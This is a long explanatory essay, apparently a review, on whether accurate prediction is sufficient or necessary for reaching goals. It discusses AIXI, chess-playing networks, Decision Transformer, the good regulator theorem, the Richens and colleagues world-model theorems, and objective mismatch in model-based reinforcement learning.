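*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a more troubling example. Solomonoff's weights depend somewhat on the programming language, and for almost any routine, however silly, the paper constructs a legitimate set of weights that makes AIXI follow it. Half the weight goes to a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the routine, and then never rewards it again. The agent therefore sticks to the routine, unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and never finds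 out that departing wouldn't end its rewards. Its forecasts about what it will actually see may still be excellent. Hutter had pointed out in 2003 that an agent's forecasts must also become accurate for the actions it doesn't take. Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, accept that a bad choice of weights can keep AIXI from ever becoming optimal.

The agent is wrong about what would happen if it broke the routine, so this case isn't quite a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. But it shows that for the claim to hold, the predictor must be right even about actions nobody has tried, which a perfect record so far doesn't guarantee.

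AIXI is also impossible to build. To weigh the programs, the agent must know what each would output, but some run forever without outputting anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that prediction is the easier part. A computer could get closer and closer to Solomonoff's forecasts, though it would never know how close it was. AIXI's exact choices can't be approximated this way, partly because two actions may be equally good and no approximation can confirm a tie. The method does work for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI considers only programs up to a fixed length, but even with a limit of 1,000 bits it would have to evaluate about 10³⁰¹ of them at every step.

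### Too many plans to check

The maximizing and averaging in AIXI's formula amount to a search through every possible future, and the theory ignores the computation this requires. Suppose instead that the agent's computation is limited, but it has a simulator that correctly predicts the result of any plan it is given. If there are 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. Checking them all at a trillion per second would take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. With ten more steps, it would take about 30 billion years.

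Chess has the same problem. The rules determine exactly what position follows from any move, and a beginner knows them as well as a grandmaster does. Leike and Hutter point out that this knowledge would be enough with unlimited computing power, because the player could search the whole tree of possible games. But with about 30 legal moves in each position, there are roughly 10¹¹⁸ ways to play 40 moves a side, far too many to search, so a beginner can predict the position after every move without knowing which move to play.

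This is a counterexample to one version of the sufficiency claim. The beginner has a clear goal and a sensible rule, and can correctly predict the result of any sequence of moves, but loses because there are too many sequences to examine to find the winning one. The example also supports Chen's argument that thinking of good actions is a separate ability from predicting their results.

### Predicting who will win

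A defender of the claim can reply that the beginner is making the wrong predictions. Chess players need to know who is going to win, as well as where the pieces will be after a move.

Legg and Hutter give a simpler example of the same mistake. A child at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which brings a small reward, or climb, which brings nothing until the child slides down. With their numbers, resting for the first two steps earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/4, or 0.25. An agent that perfectly predicts only the next reward will stay at the bottom forever. It needs a value function that includes rewards beyond the next step.

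With a perfect value function for chess, a player could predict who would win after each of the 30 or so legal moves and play the best one. Thirty predictions would replace a search through 10¹¹⁸ games. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses an imperfect version of this idea, as does its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela's network produces two outputs, one that predicts the result of the game and one that indicates which moves are promising. A search uses both to focus mostly on moves that look likely or turn out well, and the program plays the move the search has examined most. Training then adjusts the first output to match how the games ended, and the second to match how often the search examined each move.

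Prediction can replace much of this search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They trained a network to predict these estimates and had it play whichever move it rated highest. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It can't have memorized its moves, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. Larger networks predicted and played better.

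Search still helped, however. Ruoss and colleagues compared several programs in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value predictions only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value predictions only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 95.4% |
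| Stockfish, as used to train that network | 2711 | 99.8% |

Tournament ratings aren't comparable with ratings against people. By the usual rating formula, AlphaZero or Leela with search would take more than 90% of the points against the same program without search. Comparisons between programs are rough because they differ in their training and in how much of the game they can see, but adding search to a given program clearly helps. More recent networks play better from prediction alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its suggested moves. The network beat a human player rated above 2100 in all five of their games.

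### Has the search disappeared?

Critics can answer that these networks only moved the search from play to training. Producing the 15 billion Stockfish estimates that Ruoss and colleagues used would have taken 8,864 days of search on a single processor, or about 24 years. Training compressed the results of that search into a network that could reuse them in positions it had never seen. Leela's suggested moves also come from search, because it is trained to imitate one.

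Some of the search may continue inside the network. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's move-suggesting network without its external search. They changed a piece on the board so that the best move changed, then copied the network's internal activity for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. The squares where a piece would land two moves later in the best line of play mattered unusually often to the network's choice of move. They could also read that later move from the network's internal activity. So the network had learned to look ahead in some positions without being programmed to.

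Sandmann and colleagues then found thousands of puzzles in which the correct move appeared in the middle layers of the network but a quieter one replaced it in the final output, even when the correct move led to checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally. When they adjusted the network to counteract its preference for safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value prediction was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, but the part that suggested moves didn't use this prediction. A defender of the sufficiency claim would call this a failure of the rule for choosing, because a program that compared the two values would have avoided nearly all of these mistakes.

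The critics are right that a good value function is hard to acquire and that acquiring it may involve planning, but the sufficiency claim concerns only what a predictor can do once it is accurate. A chess player who sees the right move at a glance is still intelligent, even if learning to do so took thousands of games and years of slow calculation. The more serious worry is that "prediction" is being stretched to include everything that makes chess difficult. If predicting who will win requires working out how both sides should play, prediction is sufficient only because it includes planning.

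### It depends on what you can ask

Suppose a lock has 100 switches, each either up or down, and only one setting opens it. A predictor that can predict whether any particular setting will work isn't much help for finding it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰, and checking a trillion a second could take 40 billion years.

Now suppose the predictor can also determine whether any solution exists, including when some of the switches are fixed. We first ask whether any setting opens the lock. If one does, we ask whether there is a solution with the first switch up. If there is, we put the switch up. Otherwise we put it down, since any solution must have it down. We then keep the first switch fixed and ask about the second, and so on. The lock is open after at most 101 questions. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it reduces finding a solution to a series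 of decisions about whether one exists.

The same method works for the 10 actions at each of 20 steps. The first question is whether any plan succeeds. If one does, the questions at each step are whether a successful plan continues with the first action, then the second, and so on. Each step needs at most nine questions, because if the first nine actions all fail, the tenth must work. This takes at most 181 questions instead of 10²⁰ simulations.

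These questions count as predictions, because asking whether a solution exists with the first switch up is the same as asking whether someone who tried every such setting would ever open the lock. But for many puzzles of this kind, nobody knows a fast way to answer. A fast method that worked for all of them would prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP is a famous open problem in computer science.

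The questions also have to be the right ones. A computer can quickly determine whether a large number has factors besides 1 and itself, but that doesn't reveal what they are. Asking instead whether the number has a factor above 1 and below some limit, and halving the range after each answer, could find a factor of a 2,000-bit number in about 1,000 questions. Accuracy matters too. If each answer about the lock is right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 100 right in a row is about 37%.

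A perfect predictor and a goal are not enough to decide what to do if the predictor can only predict the results of a complete plan and there is limited time to test plans. They are enough if it can also predict the best outcome achievable from any situation, but then the predictor has already done the difficult part of planning. Hutter himself wrote in 2003 that active problems such as playing games "cannot be reduced to induction systems", meaning systems that only learn to predict.

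*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a way around this. Its agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward it will get if it takes each available action and then carries on behaving as it does now, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't simulate its surroundings or plan ahead. These predictions are much easier to learn than how well a perfect player would do, because the agent can wait and see what reward it gets. As its predictions improve, it makes better choices. Those choices change the rewards it should expect, so it updates its predictions and then improves its choices again.

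Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best possible reward in any environment its hypotheses cover. It has to keep taking occasional random actions, which would also free it from an empty threat like the one that traps AIXI. The proof also requires the agent's initial hypotheses to include the truth about its own future rewards, a demanding condition because those rewards depend on the agent itself. Reaching the chosen margin may also take a very long time. Still, AIQI is the best theoretical support for the sufficiency claim, because all of its planning ability comes from predicting its future rewards and choosing the action with the highest prediction. Genewein and colleagues cite it as evidence that the predictor could take over most of what AIXI does.

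### Pushing the barometer needle

An agent can also predict accurately and act badly if it mistakes a sign of an event for its cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Suppose storms come on 20% of days, and the needle falls before 90% of storms but also on 10% of calm days. Over 100 days, it falls before 18 storms and on 8 calm days, so the chance of a storm after it falls is 18/26, or 69%. When it doesn't fall, the chance is only 3%.

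A farmer who wants rain and applies the standard rule to these accurate forecasts would push the needle down, but the chance of a storm would remain 20%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two cases. The probability of a storm given that the needle falls is 69%, but the probability given do(push the needle down) is 20%. Watching the barometer longer would only make the farmer's estimate of the 69% more exact. To learn the 20%, the farmer has to try pushing the needle or know something about how barometers work.

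If prediction includes knowing what would happen after a given action, a perfect predictor wouldn't make this mistake. AIXI also avoids it, because its formula feeds actions into the programs and computes what follows, without ever using an action as evidence about the world. But a system that has learned only from watching can predict everything it sees and still make the mistake.

AI researchers ran into the problem when they tried to turn predictors directly into agents. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues trained a network on records of what an agent saw, what it did, and how much reward it went on to collect. To make the network act, they gave it a situation and a high target reward, and asked it to predict what an agent about to earn that reward would do. The method rivalled the standard ways of learning from recorded data on Atari games and simulated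 robots. In one demonstration, a network trained only on random walks through a maze-like graph found the shortest routes.

Copying people who got good results can fail when those results came from luck. Suppose half of the people in the records took a certain £1, and the other half made a bet that won £10 one time in twenty and otherwise lost £1. The bet loses 45p on average. But everyone who ended up with £10 had made the bet, so a network asked to act like someone who gets £10 will bet every time. The network correctly predicts which action people probably took if they got £10, but the decision depends on how much people can expect to get from each action.

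Paster, McIlraith and Ba described this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) and demonstrated it with a gambling task and two games that involve chance. They solved it by grouping past records in a way that didn't depend on luck and giving the network each group's average result as its target. In the example, the bet would then have a target of −45p, and the network would take the £1.

In *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), Ortega and colleagues described a different problem, which they called "delusions". Suppose a network learns from records of an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. The prize is on the left half the time. When the network has to act, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it correctly predicts that the expert would open each box half the time. It picks at random and chooses the left box. In the records, the prize was there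 whenever the expert chose the left box, so the network now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the chance is still 50%. It has treated its own guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer. A language model imitating an expert can similarly make a guess and then continue as though the expert had good reason for it.

The solution is to treat the network's own actions as interventions, as AIXI does. Ortega and colleagues showed that training can teach this if the network gets feedback on what the right action would have been in the situations its own choices lead to. Similarly, Douglas and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that training a model on its own actions removes such delusions. It also removes a related fault, in which a model plays too cautiously because it expects its own later actions to be poor.

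Watching others can teach more than these failures suggest. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks only on records of experts who experimented to find out what caused what, then used what they found. The networks learned this general strategy from the records, though they still had to intervene to discover new causal links. When later allowed to act, they ran their own experiments and used links that had never appeared in their training.

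After training a model to predict recorded behaviour, developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and learns from the results of its own choices. Genewein and colleagues still warn that observing someone else's behaviour may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. They consider it an open question how far reinforcement learning teaches models to make decisions internally, and how far models still need a separate mechanism for planning.

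## Can anything reach its goals without predicting?

The necessity claim is that nothing can reliably reach varied goals without predicting accurately. Examples cannot prove it, because some untried design might be an exception. Its defenders have therefore looked for theorems that cover every possible agent.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that responds to events so as to control an outcome, like a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if the outcome varied as little as possible. They measured variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

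1. Suppose that in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes.
2. It could reduce the variation by always making the response that leads to the more common outcome.
3. So a regulator that keeps variation to the minimum gets only one outcome from each state of the system.
4. If several responses lead to that outcome, switching between them achieves nothing. The simplest of the best regulators therefore makes one fixed response to each state.

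They called such a regulator a model because the system's state determines what the regulator does, and they concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that their paper has been cited more than 1,700 times, but that people dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) writes that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. The proof assumes that the regulator can see the system's state directly, so a device that copied the state to its output could count as a model. A device that did the same thing in every state could also count, if that kept the outcome steady. The theorem measures success by how little the outcome varies (its entropy), so a heater that keeps a room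 at exactly 5°C succeeds even if the room is too cold. A regulator can also respond to the present state in a fixed way without knowing what will happen next.

Wentworth proved a better version of the good regulator theorem, in which the regulator gets information before it knows what decision it will face. Suppose someone reads a long weather report in the evening and can keep only a short note for the morning. If the only decision is whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10%, the note can read "take it" or "leave it". If the decision might instead be about hanging out washing, painting a fence or holding a wedding outdoors, each of which makes sense below a different chance of rain, the note has to record the chance itself. The theorem assumes that the regulator decides optimally and stores no more information than it needs, and that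 the possible decisions are varied enough that any two different forecasts would lead to different choices in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system.

The example shows why the necessity claim mentions varied goals. Many different decisions require a forecast, even though a single decision may require only a yes or no.

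### When conditions change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies a similar idea to cause and effect. An agent observes some facts and makes a decision. Its surroundings then change, and it has to decide well again, knowing what changed but without any practice in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so judging who is most at risk requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

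The barometer example shows how an agent's decisions can reveal such knowledge. Storms come on 20% of days, but on 69% of the days when the needle falls. Suppose it is worth bringing in the washing when the chance of a storm is above 50%, so the agent brings it in whenever the needle falls. We then tell the agent that someone is pushing the needle down on a certain fraction of days, chosen at random. If it understands that pushing the needle doesn't cause storms, it will trust the needle less as that fraction rises. The chance of a storm when the needle is down drops to 50% if someone pushes it on one day in seven, and above that fraction the agent should leave the washing out. An agent that had learned only the original correlation would keep bringing it in. The fraction at which the agent starts leaving the washing out also indicates how reliable it thinks the needle is.

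Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides optimally under every such change, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences how well the agent does. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which different effects happen to cancel. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

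The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interference in every part of their surroundings, which is a strong requirement. It also covers only decisions that don't affect those surroundings, such as diagnosing a patient. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this second restriction.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Agents that change the world by acting are the subject of *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper makes three main assumptions:

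- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another stays the same over time.
- The agent can receive goals that consist of several steps, such as getting to the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher. It can also receive a choice between two or more such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
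- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent would.

The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone built or trained the agent, or on whether its preferences are consistent.

A small environment from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) helps show how the proof works. An agent stands on the middle square of a row of five and can try to move left or right. Each attempt either works or leaves it where it is, and the chance of success may differ between left and right. A successful move past either end takes the agent back to the middle. Suppose its goal is to reach one of the ends and then return to the middle on the next step. It will eventually reach an end, so its success depends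 on whether the last move works. If it is good at reaching its goals, it will go in whichever direction works more often.

That choice reveals which direction is more reliable but not how reliable it is. To find the number, Richens and colleagues give the agent a choice between two goals that amount to bets. In the row of squares, the agent will try to move right from the middle ten times, returning to the middle after each success. If its very first move is an attempt to go left, its goal is for at most k of the ten attempts to work. If its first move is an attempt to go right, its goal is for more than k to work. Here are the odds if moves to the right work 70% of the time:

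| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

With 10 attempts, a perfect agent switches from right to left when k reaches 7, so an observer can estimate the probability as 7/10. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 70, and the estimate would be accurate to about one percentage point. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the observer can recover a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

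An imperfect agent gives a rougher estimate. If it succeeds only half as often as a perfect agent, it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 60% to 80%. In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The observer's error shrinks as the agent becomes more successful or can handle longer goals. Even if the agent succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the observer could estimate the 70% to within about two percentage points, provided the agent kept up that rate on goals of 10,001 steps. This result is stronger than the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, which allow an agent's beliefs to be consistent but wrong, because the observer recovers the environment's actual probabilities.

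Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or look for an engineer. Its choice is similar to the one in the proof, although the proof's goals look artificial because nobody ordinarily hopes for at most seven successes in ten. Suppose the repair takes ten steps, all of which must work, and the robot finds an engineer half the time. If each step works 95% of the time, the repair succeeds 60% of the time, so the robot should attempt it. If each step works 90% of the time, the repair succeeds only 35% of the time, so the robot should look for the engineer. A small error in the robot's estimate of how often each step works can therefore lead it to make the wrong choice.

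Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. On the row of squares, an agent that wants to be one square further right on its next move should try to move right, whether that works 90% or 10% of the time. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can work out these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are all optimal.

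An agent can also do without prediction when its goal has no deadline and allows unlimited attempts. For example, an agent that moved left and right at random would eventually reach any square in the row. Natural selection produced eyes and wings in roughly this way, through enormous numbers of variations, without foresight. The necessity claim is plausible only for goals that must be reached in limited time or with few attempts, as the word "reliably" suggests.

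Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As they gave agents more experience and asked about longer goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.17 to 0.03. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model when there is one, but not that agents trained without a model also have one.

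Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. The conclusion still holds for an agent that chooses partly at random, provided that its success rate is more than half the highest possible. Such an agent must still favour the better bet whenever the odds differ widely, although the resulting estimate is less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed, because choices between two sequences are enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines memory rather than choices, and specifically what an agent must retain from its past to do well.

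### Thermostats, bacteria and fielders

A thermostat seems to reach its goal without predicting anything. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Conant and Ashby considered this a primitive kind of regulation, because the temperature has to go wrong before the device can correct it. A cow can also correct its temperature this way. If its blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body responds before its blood cools, so its temperature rises without falling first.

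The thermostat does depend on heating to warm the room. If someone wired it to a cooler by mistake, it would keep chilling a cold room. But the designer made the prediction that heating would work, and the thermostat can't revise it. Its goals are also limited to correcting the current temperature. If the owner wants the room warm at seven in the morning and the underfloor heating takes three hours, an ordinary thermostat will start too late.

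The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by a rule almost as simple. It swims in a straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of nutrients is rising, so it gradually moves towards the food. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth remarked that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, but the models they actually use for it are simple dynamical ones. One could say that the bacterium predicts that a rising concentration will keep rising, and its rule works only where this is usually true. But it can't deliberately swim away from food to get round a barrier, as the spider *Portia* does when it takes a detour to its prey.

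Catching a high ball is a better counterexample, because it seems to require calculating where the ball will land. A fielder can instead use the gaze heuristic: once the ball is high in the air, watch it and run so that the angle of gaze stays constant. At an angle of 45 degrees, a ball 20 metres above eye level is 20 metres away along the ground, and a ball 5 metres up is 5 metres away. If the angle stays the same, the height and the distance reach zero together, so the fielder meets the ball without having to know in advance where it will come down.

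A constant angle shows that the fielder is on course for a catch, so in a sense the heuristic involves prediction. But the fielder can't use it to judge whether the ball is within reach, whether to leave it to a teammate, or where to stand before the next ball. A fielder who decides these things well must be using something else.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this style of behaviour could go much further. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep checking its surroundings instead of representing them internally. His laboratory's robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting soda cans. Its fingers closed when something came between them, and its arm pulled back once they had closed. No part of the robot signalled to the others that it had found a can. If someone handed Herbert a can, it took it and carried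 on as if it had found the can itself. This design made Herbert robust in a changing office, but it only collected cans, and giving it a different goal meant giving it different behaviours.

These four cases show that some behaviour can succeed without prediction, but they don't refute the necessity claim, because none of these rules can serve varied goals. An agent following any of them also responds from moment to moment to what it senses, so it resembles the one-step agents that Richens and colleagues excluded.

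### Learning without a model

Reinforcement learning poses a more serious challenge, because it can produce systems with a wide range of abilities even when nobody trains them to model anything. In the simplest methods, the system tries actions, and training makes those followed by good results more likely in similar situations. Many other methods also train a value function. Researchers call either kind of method "model-free" if the system doesn't learn to predict what state its actions will lead to. Richens and colleagues accept that the success of model-free agents on many different tasks has largely supported Brooks.

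They answer that a model-free method can produce an agent that has a model. If rewards depend on reaching many different long-term goals, training will favour whatever makes that possible, and by their theorem this includes information about what leads to what. As evidence that this has happened, they cite *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Thomas Bush and colleagues, which studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues found that the network's internal activity represented where it was going to push the boxes, and that changing this activity changed what it did. So at least one model-free method produced an agent that predicts the effects of its actions.

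This doesn't show that every capable model-free agent works the same way. An agent may be good at many useful tasks without being good at every goal the theorem covers. In that case, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an observer could recover an accurate model from the agent's choices.

### Could anything refute the claim?

Someone who believes that reaching goals requires prediction could describe all of these cases as implicit prediction. The bacterium predicts more food, the thermostat predicts that heating will work, and the fielder predicts a catch. By the same reasoning, a key predicts the shape of its lock. Karl Friston, who developed active inference, has written that an agent is a model of its world rather than having one. If success alone counts as evidence of prediction, the claim that goals require prediction can't be tested.

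Conant and Ashby noticed that "model" has so many possible definitions that it might seem "one could make practically any assertion one likes", including the one in their title, and make it true by adjusting the definitions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous.

The best reply is to count a system as predicting implicitly only if someone can recover the predictions. *General agents contain world models* gives a procedure for this that doesn't depend on how generously the observer interprets the system. It specifies in advance which choices to give the system and how to turn its answers into probabilities, which the observer can then compare with how often the events actually happen. Many systems would fail this test, including thermostats, bacteria and keys, because they can't respond to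 a choice between two sequences of steps.

Critics can object that the theorem guarantees that any agent good enough at the goals in the procedure will pass this test, so passing shows only that the agent is good at those goals. That is true of those goals, but the necessity claim is about varied goals in general. Suppose a robot could cook, make repairs and run errands in unfamiliar houses, usually at the first attempt, but the probabilities recovered from its choices were no better than guesses. If other ways of questioning it and examining its workings also failed to find accurate predictions, that would be strong evidence against the necessity claim. Researchers could also recover a model from an agent's choices about some goals and check whether that model explains the agent's success at others.

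Another objection is that an agent can contain information without using it to predict. A machine could look up the right action for every situation and goal in a huge table. An observer could recover the environment's probabilities from the machine's choices, but the machine wouldn't be predicting anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

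But such a table would be impossibly large. The row of five squares has ten combinations of a square and a move, so a goal that lists 20 of these in order can take 10²⁰ forms, before counting choices between goals. Any agent of a practical size would have to work out most of its answers from something much more compact, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This makes it likely that general agents use their models to predict, but it isn't a proof. So far, the theorems show that an agent good at enough different multi-step goals must contain accurate information about what its actions lead to. To show that the agent uses this information to foresee results, researchers have to look inside it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

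## Which predictions have to be accurate?

An agent that can reach many different goals must contain accurate information about what its actions lead to. But no real agent predicts everything accurately, and the agent with the smallest errors overall doesn't always make the best decisions, because an error does harm only if it changes what the agent does.

Consider again the person for whom carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 10, so that the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 10%. Suppose the chance is 5% on half of all days and 15% on the other half. Forecaster X says 8% on the drier days and 9% on the wetter ones. Forecaster Y says 0% and 50%. Their mean squared errors are:

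- X: (0.03² + 0.06²) / 2 = 0.00225
- Y: (0.05² + 0.35²) / 2 = 0.0625

Y's error is almost 28 times as large. Y's log score is infinitely bad, because it sometimes rains on days when Y put the chance of rain at zero.

Yet Y's forecasts lead to better decisions. Both of X's forecasts are below 10%, so a person who trusts X never carries the umbrella and loses an average of 10 × 10% = 1 a day. A person who trusts Y leaves it at home on the drier days, for an average loss of 0.5, and carries it on the wetter days, for a loss of 1. That averages 0.75 a day, and even someone who knew the exact chances couldn't do better. On the wetter days, X's error of 6 percentage points changes the decision because it puts the forecast below 10%, whereas Y's forecast stays above 10% despite an error of 35 points.

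For an agent with this one goal, the example refutes the identity claim, because the more accurate predictor does worse. It does not refute the sufficiency claim, since a forecaster who gave the exact chances would also lose only 0.75. A defender of the identity claim can restrict it to goal-relevant predictions, those whose accuracy can change which action best serves the goal. AI researchers arrived at much the same idea when they tried to build agents that plan.

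### Models that leave most of the world out

An agent that plans with a world model uses it to work out how good each action is. The basic calculation is

value of an action = average of (reward now + γ × value of the next state)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models "value equivalent" if they give the same answers to this calculation for all the ways of acting and all the value functions that the agent will use. Whatever else the models predict makes no difference.

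A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about the world. Suppose an action leads half the time to state A, which is worth 4, and half the time to state B, which is worth 6. A model that always predicts state C, which is worth 5, is wrong every time, but it gives the action the right value.

Such models are useful because every real model has limited capacity. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a small model that learns to predict video images. It may capture the background, which fills most of the picture, but miss the small moving objects that matter for control. Grimm and colleagues trained models either to predict the next state or to get the values right, then tested them on small tasks such as moving through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The models trained on values generally led to better behaviour, especially when they had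 little capacity.

DeepMind's program MuZero is the most impressive example. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its three networks. The first turns the board into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move, and produces a new list and a prediction of the immediate reward. The third uses each list to predict the eventual result and the move that a search would favour. Training improves only these three predictions, so the numbers needn't describe the board. MuZero searches through imagined moves as AlphaZero does, but it uses what it has learned in place of the game's rules, which AlphaZero is given.

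MuZero beat the previous best method on 42 of 57 Atari games, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. So an agent can play superhuman chess without learning to predict what the board will look like. But training an agent to predict values doesn't guarantee that it will predict them correctly. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) showed that MuZero's training method, as researchers normally use it, doesn't always find the right model or value function, and proposed corrections.

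### When better prediction doesn't improve control

If only some predictions matter, improving the others should achieve little. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, graded each model's one-step predictions by the log score, and used each model for control. Models that scored better on data from expert performances tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when the data covered the whole range of possible situations.

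They then tried to spoil a good pole-balancing model without making its predictions worse. By adjusting only the last layer of its network, about 1% of its parameters, they cut its reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving its log score. Its plans looked much the same, except at one moment when a small error had a large effect.

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) controlled which predictions contained errors. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Twelve numbers described each situation, but only six affected the task. The other six described distractions, such as an irrelevant colour. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were mostly in the distractions and 37% of the time with the other. Across 55 models, the correlation between total error and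 success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error in the six relevant numbers.

The test's design guaranteed part of this result, because the planner used only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others couldn't affect its plans. Two further tests are more informative. When Wang and colleagues changed the task so that the colour showed which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with errors in the colour fell from 97% to 82%, although the model hadn't changed. They also trained a model on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned what picking up the key does, and it failed every time.

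Their measure of relevant error didn't correctly rank the seven models that had learned from data, either. The model with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time, because it ignored the distractions entirely and the futures it predicted drifted away from anything in its training. So besides identifying which features matter, a model has to accurately predict the particular events on which success depends and the situations it reaches when predicting several steps ahead.

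Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found a similar mismatch in a model that learns from images and predicts an internal summary of the next image instead of the image itself. They gave an already trained model five more passes through its data and tested it after each pass on a block-pushing task. The first pass cut its one-step error by 32% and raised its success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four cut the error by another 11%, but the success rate ended at 94.7%. In a task that required moving between two rooms, cutting the error by 93% had no detectable benefit.

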